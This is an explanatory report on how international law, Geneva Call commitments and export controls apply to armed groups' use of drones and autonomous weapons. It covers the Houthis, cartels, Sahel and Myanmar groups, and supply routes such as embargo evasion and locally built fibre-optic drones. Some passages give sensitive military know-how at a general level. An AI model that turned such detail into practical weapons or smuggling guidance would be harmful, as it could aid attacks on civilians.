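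Consent is therefore more useful for getting groups to comply than for explaining why the law binds them. Common Article 3 binds each party whether or not it agrees. Bellal and Heffes argue in *Yes, I Do* that the choice of explanation directly affects how effective armed groups think the law is. Kleffner expects courts judging past crimes to base a group's obligations on those of the territorial state, but suggests that humanitarian organisations appeal to the group's own promises and ambitions. A negotiator trying to stop a rebel commander from sending drones over a town has little to gain by starting with the treaties the government signed.

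### Would a new CCW protocol cover armed groups?

A new protocol on autonomous weapons could bind armed groups, but probably not in many of the countries where they fight. The 1980 convention originally covered wars between states and some wars of national liberation. In 2001 its parties amended Article 1 to include the internal conflicts covered by Common Article 3. Under the amended article, each party to such a conflict on a member state's territory, including armed groups, must apply the treaty's prohibitions and restrictions. The treaty still does not cover riots and isolated acts of violence.

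The amendment applies only to states that have accepted it. The United Nations' official record, *Amendement à l'article premier de la Convention sur l'interdiction ou la limitation*, lists 90 such states and shows that the amendment came into force on May 18, 2004. The convention's other 38 parties have not accepted the wider scope. The list in *Amendment to Article I of the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*, from the Dutch government's Verdragenbank database, includes the United States, Russia, China, Colombia, Iraq and Lebanon, but not Israel, Mali or Pakistan.

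Other countries with serious internal conflicts are not parties to the convention. According to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, they include Yemen, Myanmar, Libya, Syria, Somalia, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Sudan signed in 1981 but never became a party. If a new protocol followed the amended article, rebels in Colombia would have duties under it once Colombia accepted it and it came into force, but rebels in Myanmar would not.

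The drafters could partly avoid this problem, because under the amended article any protocol adopted after January 1, 2002 can set its own scope. States set a precedent in 1996, when they wrote internal conflicts and armed groups into the CCW's revised mine protocol itself. Pakistan accepted that protocol, so the mine rules cover groups fighting there even though Pakistan hasn't accepted the later amendment.

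A protocol on autonomous weapons could use the same wording. Its rules would then apply to armed groups on the territory of every state that accepted it, even if that state had not accepted the 2001 amendment. Drafters could also exclude armed groups, or apply only some of the rules to them. When Mexico accepted the amendment in 2003, it declared that it reserved the right to take whatever position suited its interests on the scope of future protocols.

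Governments often worry that giving rebels legal duties will make them look legitimate. The amended article addresses this by stating that applying the treaty to a group doesn't change its legal status. Kleffner considers the worry confused, since a state that commits atrocities is still a legal person but is not legitimate. Excluding armed groups for this reason would also mean that a government's troops had to follow the new rules while the rebels they were fighting did not.

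### What a group must do before it launches a drone

Suppose rebels capture the brigade's loitering munition and send it to search the same 5 km box for 30 minutes. If the law binds them, their commander has the same duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions as the brigade's commander, and usually doesn't have to approve each vehicle as a target.

Rebels without reconnaissance aircraft have fewer feasible ways to find out who is in the target area, but poor equipment doesn't entitle them to attack without checking.

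Only states have a duty to conduct **weapons reviews**. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies to states that have joined the treaty, and Additional Protocol II has no equivalent. A rebel engineer could therefore install new target-recognition software and let a crew use it the same day, without review by a lawyer or an independent tester. A commander who doesn't know the software's error rate will still struggle to show that the group took feasible precautions, but no institution has to check that rate before the first attack.

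Even a conscientious group would have trouble testing the drone properly. If it shows the software 30 civilian lorries and the software mistakes none of them for an air-defence vehicle, the true error rate could still be almost 10 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, the software would misidentify about 48 of the 500 lorries on a busy motorway. If it made no mistakes with the 300 lorries of an army's test, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 1 percent.

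### Three users of the same drone

The legal position depends considerably on who uses the drone, even if the drone, its software and its search area stay the same. The table compares the Houthis, an organised movement that seized Yemen's capital in 2014 and went on to govern much of the north, with a Mexican drug cartel and a lone attacker in a country at peace.

| Body of law | Houthis | Drug cartel | Lone attacker |
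|---|---|---|---|
| Common Article 3 and customary humanitarian law | Apply | Apply only if the violence is intense enough and the cartel organised enough | Do not apply |
| Additional Protocol II | Applies to fighting with Yemeni government forces | Does not apply, because Mexico has not joined it | Does not apply |
| A new CCW protocol | Would not apply through Yemen, which is outside the CCW | Could apply if Mexico accepted it and there was an armed conflict | Would not apply |
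| National criminal law | Applies | Applies | Applies |

**The Houthis** are the clearest case of a non-state armed group bound by humanitarian law, because they have a leadership, hold territory, run military operations and negotiate with governments. If they send the drone against the Yemeni army's air-defence vehicles, their commander has the duties described above. The attack may be lawful under humanitarian law and still be a serious crime under Yemeni law.

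Additional Protocol II covers only part of the Houthis' fighting. Yemen has joined the protocol, but it doesn't apply when a foreign state fights an armed group abroad, so it would not govern an exchange of fire between the Houthis and Israel. Common Article 3 and customary law would still apply, unless the Houthis were fighting under the control of another state such as Iran, in which case the law of wars between states would apply. A change of government can also change which rules apply. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database*, the ICRC reclassified the war in Afghanistan as non-international after a new Afghan government took office in June 2002, although foreign troops were still fighting the Taliban.

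Humanitarian law can bind a cartel even if it fights for money, because the usual test is how organised the group is and how intense the violence is, not why it fights. This is sensible because motives are often hard to separate. The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* (2019) found that political, religious and criminal interests were increasingly blurred among armed groups. Lawyers disagree about whether any of the violence in Mexico passes the test. In October 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, but a government's announcement doesn't create an armed conflict under the law.

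Alliances between cartels could affect whether the law binds them. Under the ICRC's 2025 commentary, discussed in the ICRC's *If it ain't broke, don't fix it* (2026), lawyers may add together the violence between a common enemy and several organised groups that coordinate closely enough. Suppose three allied cartels have each had ten serious clashes with the army. Each cartel alone might fall short of the threshold of violence, but the coalition's thirty clashes could meet it. The commentary's wording still requires each cartel to be organised in its own right.

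If there is an armed conflict, the cartel's leaders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and take precautions when using the drone. But the army may then attack the cartel's fighters because they are fighters, whereas police may generally kill only as a last resort to protect life. A government could therefore be tempted to classify a crime problem as an armed conflict. Without an armed conflict, Mexican criminal law governs the drone attack, and human rights law limits how the state responds. Pejic notes it is generally accepted that human rights law does not bind the non-state side, even in an armed conflict.

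**The lone attacker** has no organisation and isn't a party to any conflict. If such a person sends the drone over a city, prosecutors can bring charges such as murder, terrorism and illegal possession of explosives without needing a rule on human control. Someone who releases a weapon intending it to kill can't normally escape a murder charge by arguing that the software picked the victim.

A person acting outside any armed force can still commit a war crime if the act is closely connected to an existing war. In December 1945 a British military court in Essen tried German civilians, as well as soldiers, over the lynching of captured Allied airmen, and convicted some of them. A civilian who launched a drone at wounded soldiers in a war zone could face a similar charge.

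### Do armed groups keep their promises?

Rebels have some reasons to obey the law even when no court can enforce it against them. They may want foreign support, the goodwill of the people they live among, or a reputation that will help them govern after the war. Some make unilateral declarations setting out the rules they will follow.

The best-known attempt to turn such promises into a system comes from Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation that began work in 2000. The ICRC's *Geneva Call, Puntland State of Somalia Adhering to a Total Ban* explains that armed groups can't join the mine ban treaty, so Geneva Call created a deed of commitment that lets them accept the treaty's norms. A group that signs promises to give up anti-personnel mines, cooperate with monitoring, and enforce the ban through orders, training and discipline. Geneva Call's *Deed of Commitment* states that signing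 doesn't affect the group's legal status, and it allows Geneva Call to publicise violations. Kleffner reports that 41 groups had signed deeds on mines or on protecting children by 2011.

Early results were encouraging. Geneva Call's progress report for 2007 found that 29 signatories, nearly all at the time, had cooperated with monitoring, and that 21 had reportedly taken steps to enforce the ban. *Engaging Armed NSAs in a Landmine Ban* (Bongard) reported that signatories had mostly stopped using the mines and that some had destroyed their stockpiles. Eight other groups had promised to ban or limit the mines without signing the deed. *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (Bongard and Somer, 2011) concluded that such arrangements can improve compliance with at least some rules.

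Bongard worked for Geneva Call, so this is partly the organisation's assessment of its own work. The groups that signed may also have been those already most willing to give up mines. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines signed in 2000 during an upsurge in fighting, which suggests real commitment. But according to the ICRC, it had favoured a ban before the deed existed and had no way to formalise one. The deed may have helped it keep a promise it already wanted to make, which is useful but different from persuading a group that depends on mines to give them up.

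Many other armed groups still use anti-personnel mines. In 2025, Landmine Monitor reported that armed groups had used them in ten countries that belong to the mine ban treaty, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria, and in India, Myanmar and Pakistan, which have not joined it. Mines are cheap and useful to a group that can't match an army's firepower, and autonomous drones may become attractive for the same reason.

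Geneva Call has since extended its work to other rules. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it engaged 186 armed groups and de facto authorities during the year and received 15 new written commitments in six countries. It also carried out nine comprehensive reviews of existing commitments and held eight confidential sessions with groups about their compliance. Confidentiality makes it easier for a commander to admit a problem, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how serious the problem was or whether the group fixed it.

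The report describes some specific improvements. An external evaluation in Myanmar found changes in knowledge and behaviour, and a member of one armed group said that it had stopped executing captured fighters. In southern Thailand, the Barisan Revolusi Nasional (BRN), a separatist movement, reported that it had tightened age checks on recruits and circulated guidance on limiting explosives that victims set off. Yet casualties in the region rose by 7.6 percent in 2025, and about 55 percent of them were civilians. Geneva Call doesn't attribute all of these casualties to the BRN, and there might have been more without Geneva Call's work. But a fall in civilian casualties would be stronger evidence of compliance than better internal rules.

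#### Legitimacy, and the lack of a reward

A desire for legitimacy restrains armed groups most when they expect to govern. They may need foreign governments to trade with them and aid agencies to work in their territory. After rebels overthrew the Assad government in Syria in December 2024, Geneva Call shifted its work there towards the new transitional authorities. Commanders who hope to move from rebellion into government have a reason to avoid a reputation for killing civilians. A good reputation is much less useful to a cartel that makes money by frightening people.

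Rebels gain little under national law by following the laws of war. In a war between states, soldiers who follow the rules are immune from prosecution for ordinary acts of war, but rebels have no such immunity. States may prosecute them even for "acts that are not unlawful under humanitarian law", according to the ICRC's 2016 commentary (quoted in *Contorting Common Article 3*). A rebel who carefully attacks an empty military vehicle can therefore go to prison for taking up arms. If the penalty is already life imprisonment, the threat of prosecution gives that rebel little further reason to spare civilians.

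Governments could give rebels a stronger incentive to obey the law without granting them immunity during the war. Additional Protocol II encourages the authorities to grant the widest possible amnesty when the fighting ends, which the ICRC interprets as excluding suspected war criminals. A government could announce that it would grant such an amnesty, or that courts would give lighter sentences to rebels who had obeyed the law. The offer would have to be credible, because a commander who expects the next government to cancel it has little reason to take risks for it now.

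Some governments make it harder for armed groups to comply with the law by restricting contact with them. Colombian law prevents the humanitarian organisation Geneva Call from engaging armed groups directly, so it works with threatened communities instead. In the central Sahel, where governments increasingly treat such contact as a crime, Geneva Call relies partly on trusted mediators. In 2010 the US Supreme Court held that a ban on supporting listed terrorist organisations could cover training them to use humanitarian and international law to settle disputes peacefully. Governments have good reasons to stop people helping terrorists, but criminalising legal training makes it harder for armed groups to learn how to prevent unlawful drone strikes.

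### Has any group made a promise about autonomous weapons?

No armed group is confirmed to have made a commitment on autonomous weapons. Geneva Call's report mentions autonomous weapons and AI only as subjects its work will have to address. The topics it names for the 15 new commitments include food insecurity, humanitarian access and the environment. Geneva Call has helped write practical guidance on lawful drone operations, which reached an estimated 8,950 people in 2025. The guidance was for Ukraine's armed forces, but much of the advice could probably be adapted for armed groups.

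The landmine deed might already cover some autonomous weapons. It covers ordinary mines and other explosive devices that a person's presence, proximity or contact sets off. A drone that searches for people and explodes when it reaches one arguably fits that description. However, the deed's drafters were thinking of devices in the ground, and a signatory could reply that the software, not the victim, sets off the drone. The brigade's loitering munition searches for vehicles, which makes it even harder to fit under the deed.

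A new deed could require a person to approve every target, but compliance would be as hard to check in a rebel group as in an army. Approval leaves no trace on the ground, unlike a mine, which villagers and clearance teams can find months after someone laid it. A group might also refuse to share recordings of its attacks for fear that the government would obtain them.

Limits on where a group uses autonomous weapons and what it targets with them would be easier to monitor. For example, the group could promise never to send them over towns or use them against people on foot. Residents could report where the drones exploded and whom they hit, without needing to know who had approved the attack. A single strike in a town wouldn't prove a breach, since a crew might have chosen the target or jamming might have sent the drone off course. Repeated strikes would give Geneva Call enough reason to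 demand an explanation.

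## Can states keep autonomous weapons from non-state groups?

States can make autonomous weapons more expensive for armed groups and slow their spread, but they probably can't prevent it. They have the most control over finished weapons and specialised parts, which groups usually get from a friendly government. They have much less over civilian drones, and almost none over software that anyone can download. As of early December 2026, no public evidence proves that an armed group has attacked with a drone that used image recognition to choose its own target.

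### What armed groups already fly

Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed movement in Lebanon, launched three armed drones in 2006, the earliest such attack that Haugstvedt (2024) found. Ten years later, Islamic State fighters in the Iraqi city of Mosul showed that a group could do this without military drones by dropping grenades from shop-bought quadcopters. The head of US special operations later recalled a day with about 70 drones in the air.

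The practice has since spread widely. *What's driving conflict today* (2025), by ACLED, a research organisation that records political violence, counts 469 armed groups that attacked with drones in five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, by the Danish research institute DIIS, puts the number of non-state actors known to possess drones at just over 65. ACLED's total includes local militias and gangs, and one attack is enough for a group to count.

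Of all non-state groups, the Houthis in Yemen have advanced their weapons the furthest. In 2014 their most advanced weapons were rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles, according to The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*. They have since launched more than 1,800 missile and drone strikes, and some of their drones can fly 2,600 km.

The first documented drone attack by an armed group in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, came in September 2023. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) counted 245 incidents there and in neighbouring countries by July 2026 in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*. The al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM carried out the most, while the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali, has the most advanced drones. According to Lawfare, Islamic State's West African branch made its first armed drone attacks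 in December 2024, using four drones with improvised grenades.

Myanmar's resistance groups have carried out over 2,100 drone strikes since December 2021, according to ACLED's *The War From the Sky*. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) reports that drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025. That figure covers both the army and its enemy, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF). Deaths rose 600 percent in a year while attacks rose 81 percent, so the average attack killed nearly four times as many people. Mexico's defence ministry counted 260 cartel attacks with bomb-dropping drones in the first eight months of 2023, up from five in all of 2020.

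These counts are hard to reconcile, probably because they measure different things. War on the Rocks places more than 90 percent of non-state drone attacks in the Middle East and North Africa. If Myanmar's 2,100 strikes were among the rest, the world total would have to exceed 21,000.

### Who or what picks the target?

Almost all of these drones are guided in one of two ways. A pilot steers while watching video, as with the quadcopters over Mosul and most drones in Myanmar and the Sahel, or someone enters coordinates before launch, as with most long-range Houthi drones. Preset coordinates work against fixed targets such as refineries, but the drone will hit whatever is there when it arrives. In both cases a person selects the target, so neither kind is an autonomous weapon.

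Onboard target recognition, which would make a drone autonomous, is much rarer. The closest documented example held by a non-state group is an Iranian anti-aircraft missile called the 358, which the US Navy had found in shipments bound for Yemen by early 2020. American officials described it as circling an area until its infrared sensors detect an aircraft. If they are right, the Houthis already have an autonomous weapon, though it seeks heat and is no use against people on the ground.

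The word "swarm" can make a group's drones sound more autonomous than they are. On March 11, 2026, the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. Lyammouri and Milnes call this a swarm but say it doesn't meet NATO's definition, which requires the drones to act autonomously and communicate in flight. FLA videos show operators adjusting a "lock" on a moving target, which may mean that software is tracking something a person has marked, as in semi-autonomous Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance.

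Non-state groups have had less need for autonomy because controlling drones through fibre-optic cables is a cheaper way to avoid jamming. Hezbollah's newest drones use these cables, as do some Russian drones, according to *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (Stracquadanio, 2026). In a simulation by Lyammouri and Milnes, a well-equipped base stopped about 90 percent of ordinary drones but only 51 percent of fibre-optic ones. Each of these drones still needs a trained pilot, so a group with many drones and few pilots would have a reason to try target-recognition software.

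Some non-state groups may already be testing autonomous weapons. Lyammouri and Milnes found that groups are usually developing their next capability before they use the current one in public, so past strikes don't reliably show what they are testing now.

State forces have already gone further towards autonomous attacks than non-state groups. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut about two years ago in which ten drones killed at least two soldiers. The claim that AI identified the targets comes from a Ukrainian drone maker. Fibre-optic drones became common in Ukraine before they appeared in Lebanon, and target-recognition software could spread in the same way.

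#### What the UN report on Libya established

In the most commonly cited case, the forces that had the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya were fighting for the UN-recognised Government of National Accord, so the case doesn't show a non-state group using an autonomous weapon. Their targets were the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. Many of the government's fighters belonged to militias, though, so the government's loose command over them may have been all that kept the drone out of a non-state group's control.

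Two sentences are key in the UN panel's 2021 report, which Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The first says that convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or" by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. The "or" leaves it unclear which weapon hit which target. The second describes the weapons' ability to attack without a data connection, but the panel identified no particular attack in which one did so.

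The panel's report also did not establish that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. Its phrase "significant casualties" seems to refer to Pantsir air-defence systems, because the sentence follows a mention of the Pantsirs and describes them operating in a passive mode to avoid jamming. A 2021 article in The Verge, which Rešlová also reprints, took the phrase to refer to Haftar's troops. Jack McDonald of King's College London pointed out that the battle also involved howitzers and long-range rockets, which makes it even harder to attribute deaths to one type of drone.

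The panel was much firmer about arms supply, calling Turkey's introduction of advanced military technology decisive and the UN arms embargo on Libya "totally ineffective".

### Two supply routes

A non-state group can get a drone from a state sponsor or assemble one from commercial parts. A sponsor has to move weapons across borders, so navies can stop ships, inspectors can read serial numbers, and other governments can pressure the sponsor. Commercial parts are sold in thousands of ordinary transactions, and most buyers are farmers, photographers and hobbyists.

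The Houthis combine the two routes. Iran provides the designs and some critical components, and the Houthis assemble the weapons in Yemen, partly from goods that businessmen in eastern China export. The Century Foundation's researchers compiled a database of almost 140 seizures and found that when authorities close one channel, Houthi and Iranian managers quickly redirect supplies through another, and that some sailors don't know what they are carrying. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, but other countries have captured only five motors for these missiles. But *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* (AlTaher, 2026) reports that in 2025 Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis led larger seizures, which included 750 tonnes of munitions and equipment.

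Cutting off a sponsor's supplies can push a group to assemble its own weapons. Hezbollah lost its supply line through Syria when the Assad government fell. It now appears to make its fibre-optic drones locally from civilian electronics, and Stracquadanio quotes an estimate of $300 to $400 each. These drones have hurt Israeli forces, but they can't reach a city 2,000 km away, so losing the sponsor's route still limits what a group can attack.

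Commercial supply has limits too. Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, attribute the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar to commercial parts, open-source knowledge and informal networks that share it. Yet by July 2025 jamming and supply problems were crippling the resistance's fleets, according to Deutsche Welle's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025). China, which makes most of the world's small drones, had tightened its export controls in the two years before. Lyammouri and Milnes judge that a shortage of drones, not of skill, probably keeps armed groups in the Sahel from carrying out more damaging attacks. Regulators can require sellers to ask why a customer wants hundreds of drones, even though they can't stop individuals from buying single quadcopters.

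#### What a regulator could do about autonomy

Software is the hardest part of an autonomous weapon to control. Image-recognition programs are already free online, and a group needs only one copy. American export controls on encryption collapsed in the 1990s for much the same reason. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on the military use of large AI models, argues that controls should focus on training data instead.

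Controls on military data could keep some autonomous weapons from armed groups. Software that distinguishes an air-defence vehicle from a lorry needs many labelled images of air-defence vehicles, and armies hold the best ones. But a group willing to hit any lorry, or any person, can use ordinary civilian data. The controls would therefore be less effective against indiscriminate weapons than against those that can tell military targets from civilian ones.

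AI companies might also help keep autonomous weapons from non-state groups. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had stopped Russian developers who were using its coding tool to try to build a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes this case among several others and says the company shared intelligence with authorities and other firms where appropriate. However, a company can watch for such projects only on its own service, and developers who lose access can switch to an open-weight model that they run unmonitored on their own computers.

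### Export controls and their gaps

Three international arrangements restrict exports of weapons or the technology behind them. The table shows what each would cover.

| Item | Arms Trade Treaty | Missile Technology Control Regime | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range attack drone | Yes | Yes, usually in the less strict category | Yes |
| The brigade's loitering munition | Probably, as a missile or combat aircraft | No, if its range is under 300 km | Yes |
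| Shop-bought quadcopter | No | No | Usually not |
| Published recognition software | No | No | No |

The Arms Trade Treaty forbids its parties to approve an arms transfer if it would break a UN arms embargo or if they know the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports, they must assess the risk of serious violations. The treaty has no general ban on supplying armed groups. Iran has not joined, and Turkey and the United Arab Emirates have signed but not ratified. A party could lawfully sell drones to one of these countries after an honest risk assessment, and the drones could later reach a militia.

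The **Missile Technology Control Regime** is an informal agreement among 35 states, not including China or Iran. Its strictest rule, a strong presumption against export, applies to missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The largest FLA drone that Lyammouri and Milnes describe, a modified Chinese surveillance model, carries up to 10 kg. The thresholds made sense when the concern was nuclear missiles, but they cover only payload and range, not whether a person or a machine chooses the target. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* observes that one-way attack drones are becoming more like short-range missiles, which strengthens the case for updating the thresholds.

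According to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), governments negotiated the Wassenaar Arrangement as a successor to the West's Cold War export-control committee, which dissolved in 1994. Its 42 members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), but each decides for itself whether to license an export. Among drones, the dual-use list mainly covers those that can fly out of the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for half an hour if they can also cope with strong gusts. Most quadcopters don't meet these thresholds, and the lists exempt software in the public domain. Changes to the lists need consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block them.

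National controls reach a little further. *Mind the Gap* explains that the United States can generally control a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up at least 25 percent of its value. A $400 drone would need at least $100 of controlled American parts to be covered, but most parts in a cheap drone are neither American nor controlled.

#### Security Council measures

Security Council decisions can bind even states that stay out of these arrangements. Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of September 11, 2001, requires all states to stop supplying weapons to terrorists. Resolution 2370 of 2017 condemned the flow of drones and their components to Islamic State and al-Qaeda.

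However, states have never agreed on who counts as a terrorist. The Council's list includes JNIM and several Islamic State branches, but not Hezbollah. Separate embargoes cover the Houthis and the Darfur region of Sudan, but none covers Myanmar. Whether a shipment breaks international law could therefore depend on which group receives it. The embargo on the Houthis has also failed to stop shipments on what the Century Foundation calls an industrial scale.

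Tracing captured parts can show where an embargo is failing. Investigators photograph the parts, read their serial numbers and ask manufacturers who bought them. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* covers more than 800 missile and drone components from Red Sea seizures in 2024 and 2025, and presents them as evidence that Iranian-origin supplies are continuing. Such evidence makes it harder for a sponsor to deny its role. Tracing is less useful for an ordinary motor or camera that has been resold several times, and it always comes after the shipment. According to the United Nations, the Security Council has asked its Yemen panel to assess the trade in dual-use components. This request suggests that Council members know the embargo was written mainly for finished weapons.

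### Would a copy of Resolution 1540 work?

Some researchers look to the rules on weapons of mass destruction for a better model. The UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 (2004) bars every state from helping non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to outlaw attempts by these actors to get them and to control the relevant materials at home. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) noted that the Council can act much faster than governments can write a treaty, but that the result would depend on worldwide implementation.

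Security Council Resolution 1540 covers "means of delivery", including uncrewed systems, but only those specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It does not cover a drone that carries ordinary explosives, whatever the drone's software can do. In *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Nicolini considers the resolution inadequate for AI-enabled weapons because so much of the technology is intangible and has civilian uses. *UNSCR 1540*, from the Vienna disarmament centre VCDNP, describes an argument for strengthening the resolution's implementation in response to weaponised drones. Stronger implementation would help if a group tried to spread a nerve agent by drone, but it wouldn't address the attacks with conventional weapons that groups actually carry out.

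Resolution 1540 did not limit the nuclear powers' own arsenals. A similar resolution on autonomous weapons would have one political advantage, because it could let the United States and Russia keep the weapons they refuse to limit in Geneva. Countries without such weapons would have reason to resent that.

It would also be much harder to enforce than nuclear controls. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which few facilities make and guards can watch. No part of an autonomous drone is as rare. Existing controls can fail even for weapons materials that are easier to make than plutonium. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, produced its own sarin in the 1990s (GCSP, *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation*, 2018).

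Politics in the Security Council are also less favourable to controls on autonomous weapons than they were to controls on nuclear weapons. None of the permanent members wanted terrorists to have nuclear weapons, but governments often arm rebels they like. In 2018 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that criticised Iran over missiles reaching the Houthis.

A narrower resolution would have better prospects. It could forbid states to give any non-state group a finished weapon that selects its own targets, and require them to guard their stocks and license exports of military recognition software and the data behind it. It would cover the weapons that groups can't easily make, though not a quadcopter running free software. Few sponsors have a stake in that trade yet, so agreement should be easier now than after the first big transfer.

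### When does a state answer for a group it arms?

A state that arms a group is not automatically responsible for everything the group does with the weapons. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on American support for the contras, the rebels who fought Nicaragua's government. The Court held that even a decisive American role in financing, training and equipping the contras, selecting their targets and planning their operations was not enough to make the contras' crimes American acts. For that, the United States would have needed **effective control** of the operations in which the crimes took place.

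In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, **overall control**. A state meets this test if it pays and equips an organised group and also helps to organise or plan the group's military activity. In 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to adopt the test for state responsibility and kept effective control as its standard.

Suppose a government gives rebels a loitering munition, and the rebels send it over a motorway, where it hits a bus. The attack probably counts as the government's own if its officers chose the area the munition would search and ordered the launch, but probably not if they only delivered the drone and trained the crew.

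Autonomous weapons raise a question that the International Court of Justice did not have to consider in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment. The sponsor's engineers may have written the drone's target profile and may keep updating it, so they partly decide what it will hit. But the rebels still decide where and when to use it. A court would probably find that the sponsor lacks effective control unless it can also approve or block each launch.

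The law on aiding a violation makes a state responsible if it knowingly helps another state break international law. That rule could apply to Turkey's help for the Libyan government if Libyan forces used the drones unlawfully, but it doesn't directly cover help for rebels.

Other rules limit when states may arm non-state groups. Arming rebels against a foreign government usually breaks the ban on intervention, which was one of the grounds on which the United States lost to Nicaragua at the International Court of Justice in 1986. Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions also requires states "to respect and to ensure respect for" the conventions. At a minimum, a state must not encourage violations. The ICRC goes further and holds that a state must not supply weapons if it expects the recipient to use them unlawfully, and must use its influence to prevent violations. The United States disputes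 that states have such a broad duty to police others.

If the sponsor of the imaginary drone had a test report showing that it mistook one in every hundred lorries for a target, and knew that the rebels tended to attack along motorways, it would have trouble arguing that it expected lawful use. The sponsor would be responsible for its decision to supply the drone, even if the rebels alone were responsible for the attack.

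Whether Iran is legally responsible for Houthi attacks depends on facts that outsiders rarely have. The Century Foundation reports that advisers from Iran's Revolutionary Guards and Hezbollah travel to Yemen to build up Houthi capabilities and oversee attacks. Proof that an Iranian officer had directed a particular strike might meet the test of effective control. Such proof will become harder to find as the Houthis build more of their own weapons.

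A court that lacks jurisdiction cannot rule on whether a state illegally armed a non-state group. According to ACLED research reported by The Independent, Sudan's paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) get their drone technology through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming them. In March 2025, Sudan accused the Emirates before the International Court of Justice of complicity in genocide through its support for the RSF. The Court dismissed the case two months later because the Emirates had never accepted its jurisdiction over such disputes.

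### Do armed groups make limits on states pointless?

Opponents of a treaty sometimes argue that it would restrain only law-abiding armies, because armed groups would get autonomous weapons anyway. They are largely right about the armed groups. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) supported arms-control talks on these weapons but judged that the talks were "unlikely to stop motivated non-state actors from conducting attacks". In the eight years since, the parts have become cheaper and the software far better.

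States are a main source of the most dangerous groups' weapons. Without Iran's support, the Houthis would probably still be firing short-range rockets. Groups also capture weapons from armies and copy tactics that armies have tested. If states built fewer autonomous weapons that target people, sponsors would have fewer to hand over and groups would capture fewer in battle. This would do little to limit groups' access to target recognition, which civilian companies will keep improving whatever armies do.

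The argument also depends on armies needing autonomous weapons to defend themselves against groups that have them. Armies do need fast defences against drones, but even the Red Cross proposal to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people would allow a supervised gun that shoots down drones. Many armies lack far simpler protection. Defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten of the 245 incidents that Lyammouri and Milnes studied. In their simulation, giving soldiers smoke grenades and training them to hide behind the smoke cut expected casualties by 17 to 25 percent.

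Governments might also disagree about which groups to keep from getting drones. A ban on arming any non-state group would help protect Sudanese civilians from the RSF, but it would also help Myanmar's military against the resistance. ACLED attributes nearly a third of all violence by state forces against their own citizens in 2025 to Myanmar's military, which benefited when supply problems grounded the resistance's drones.
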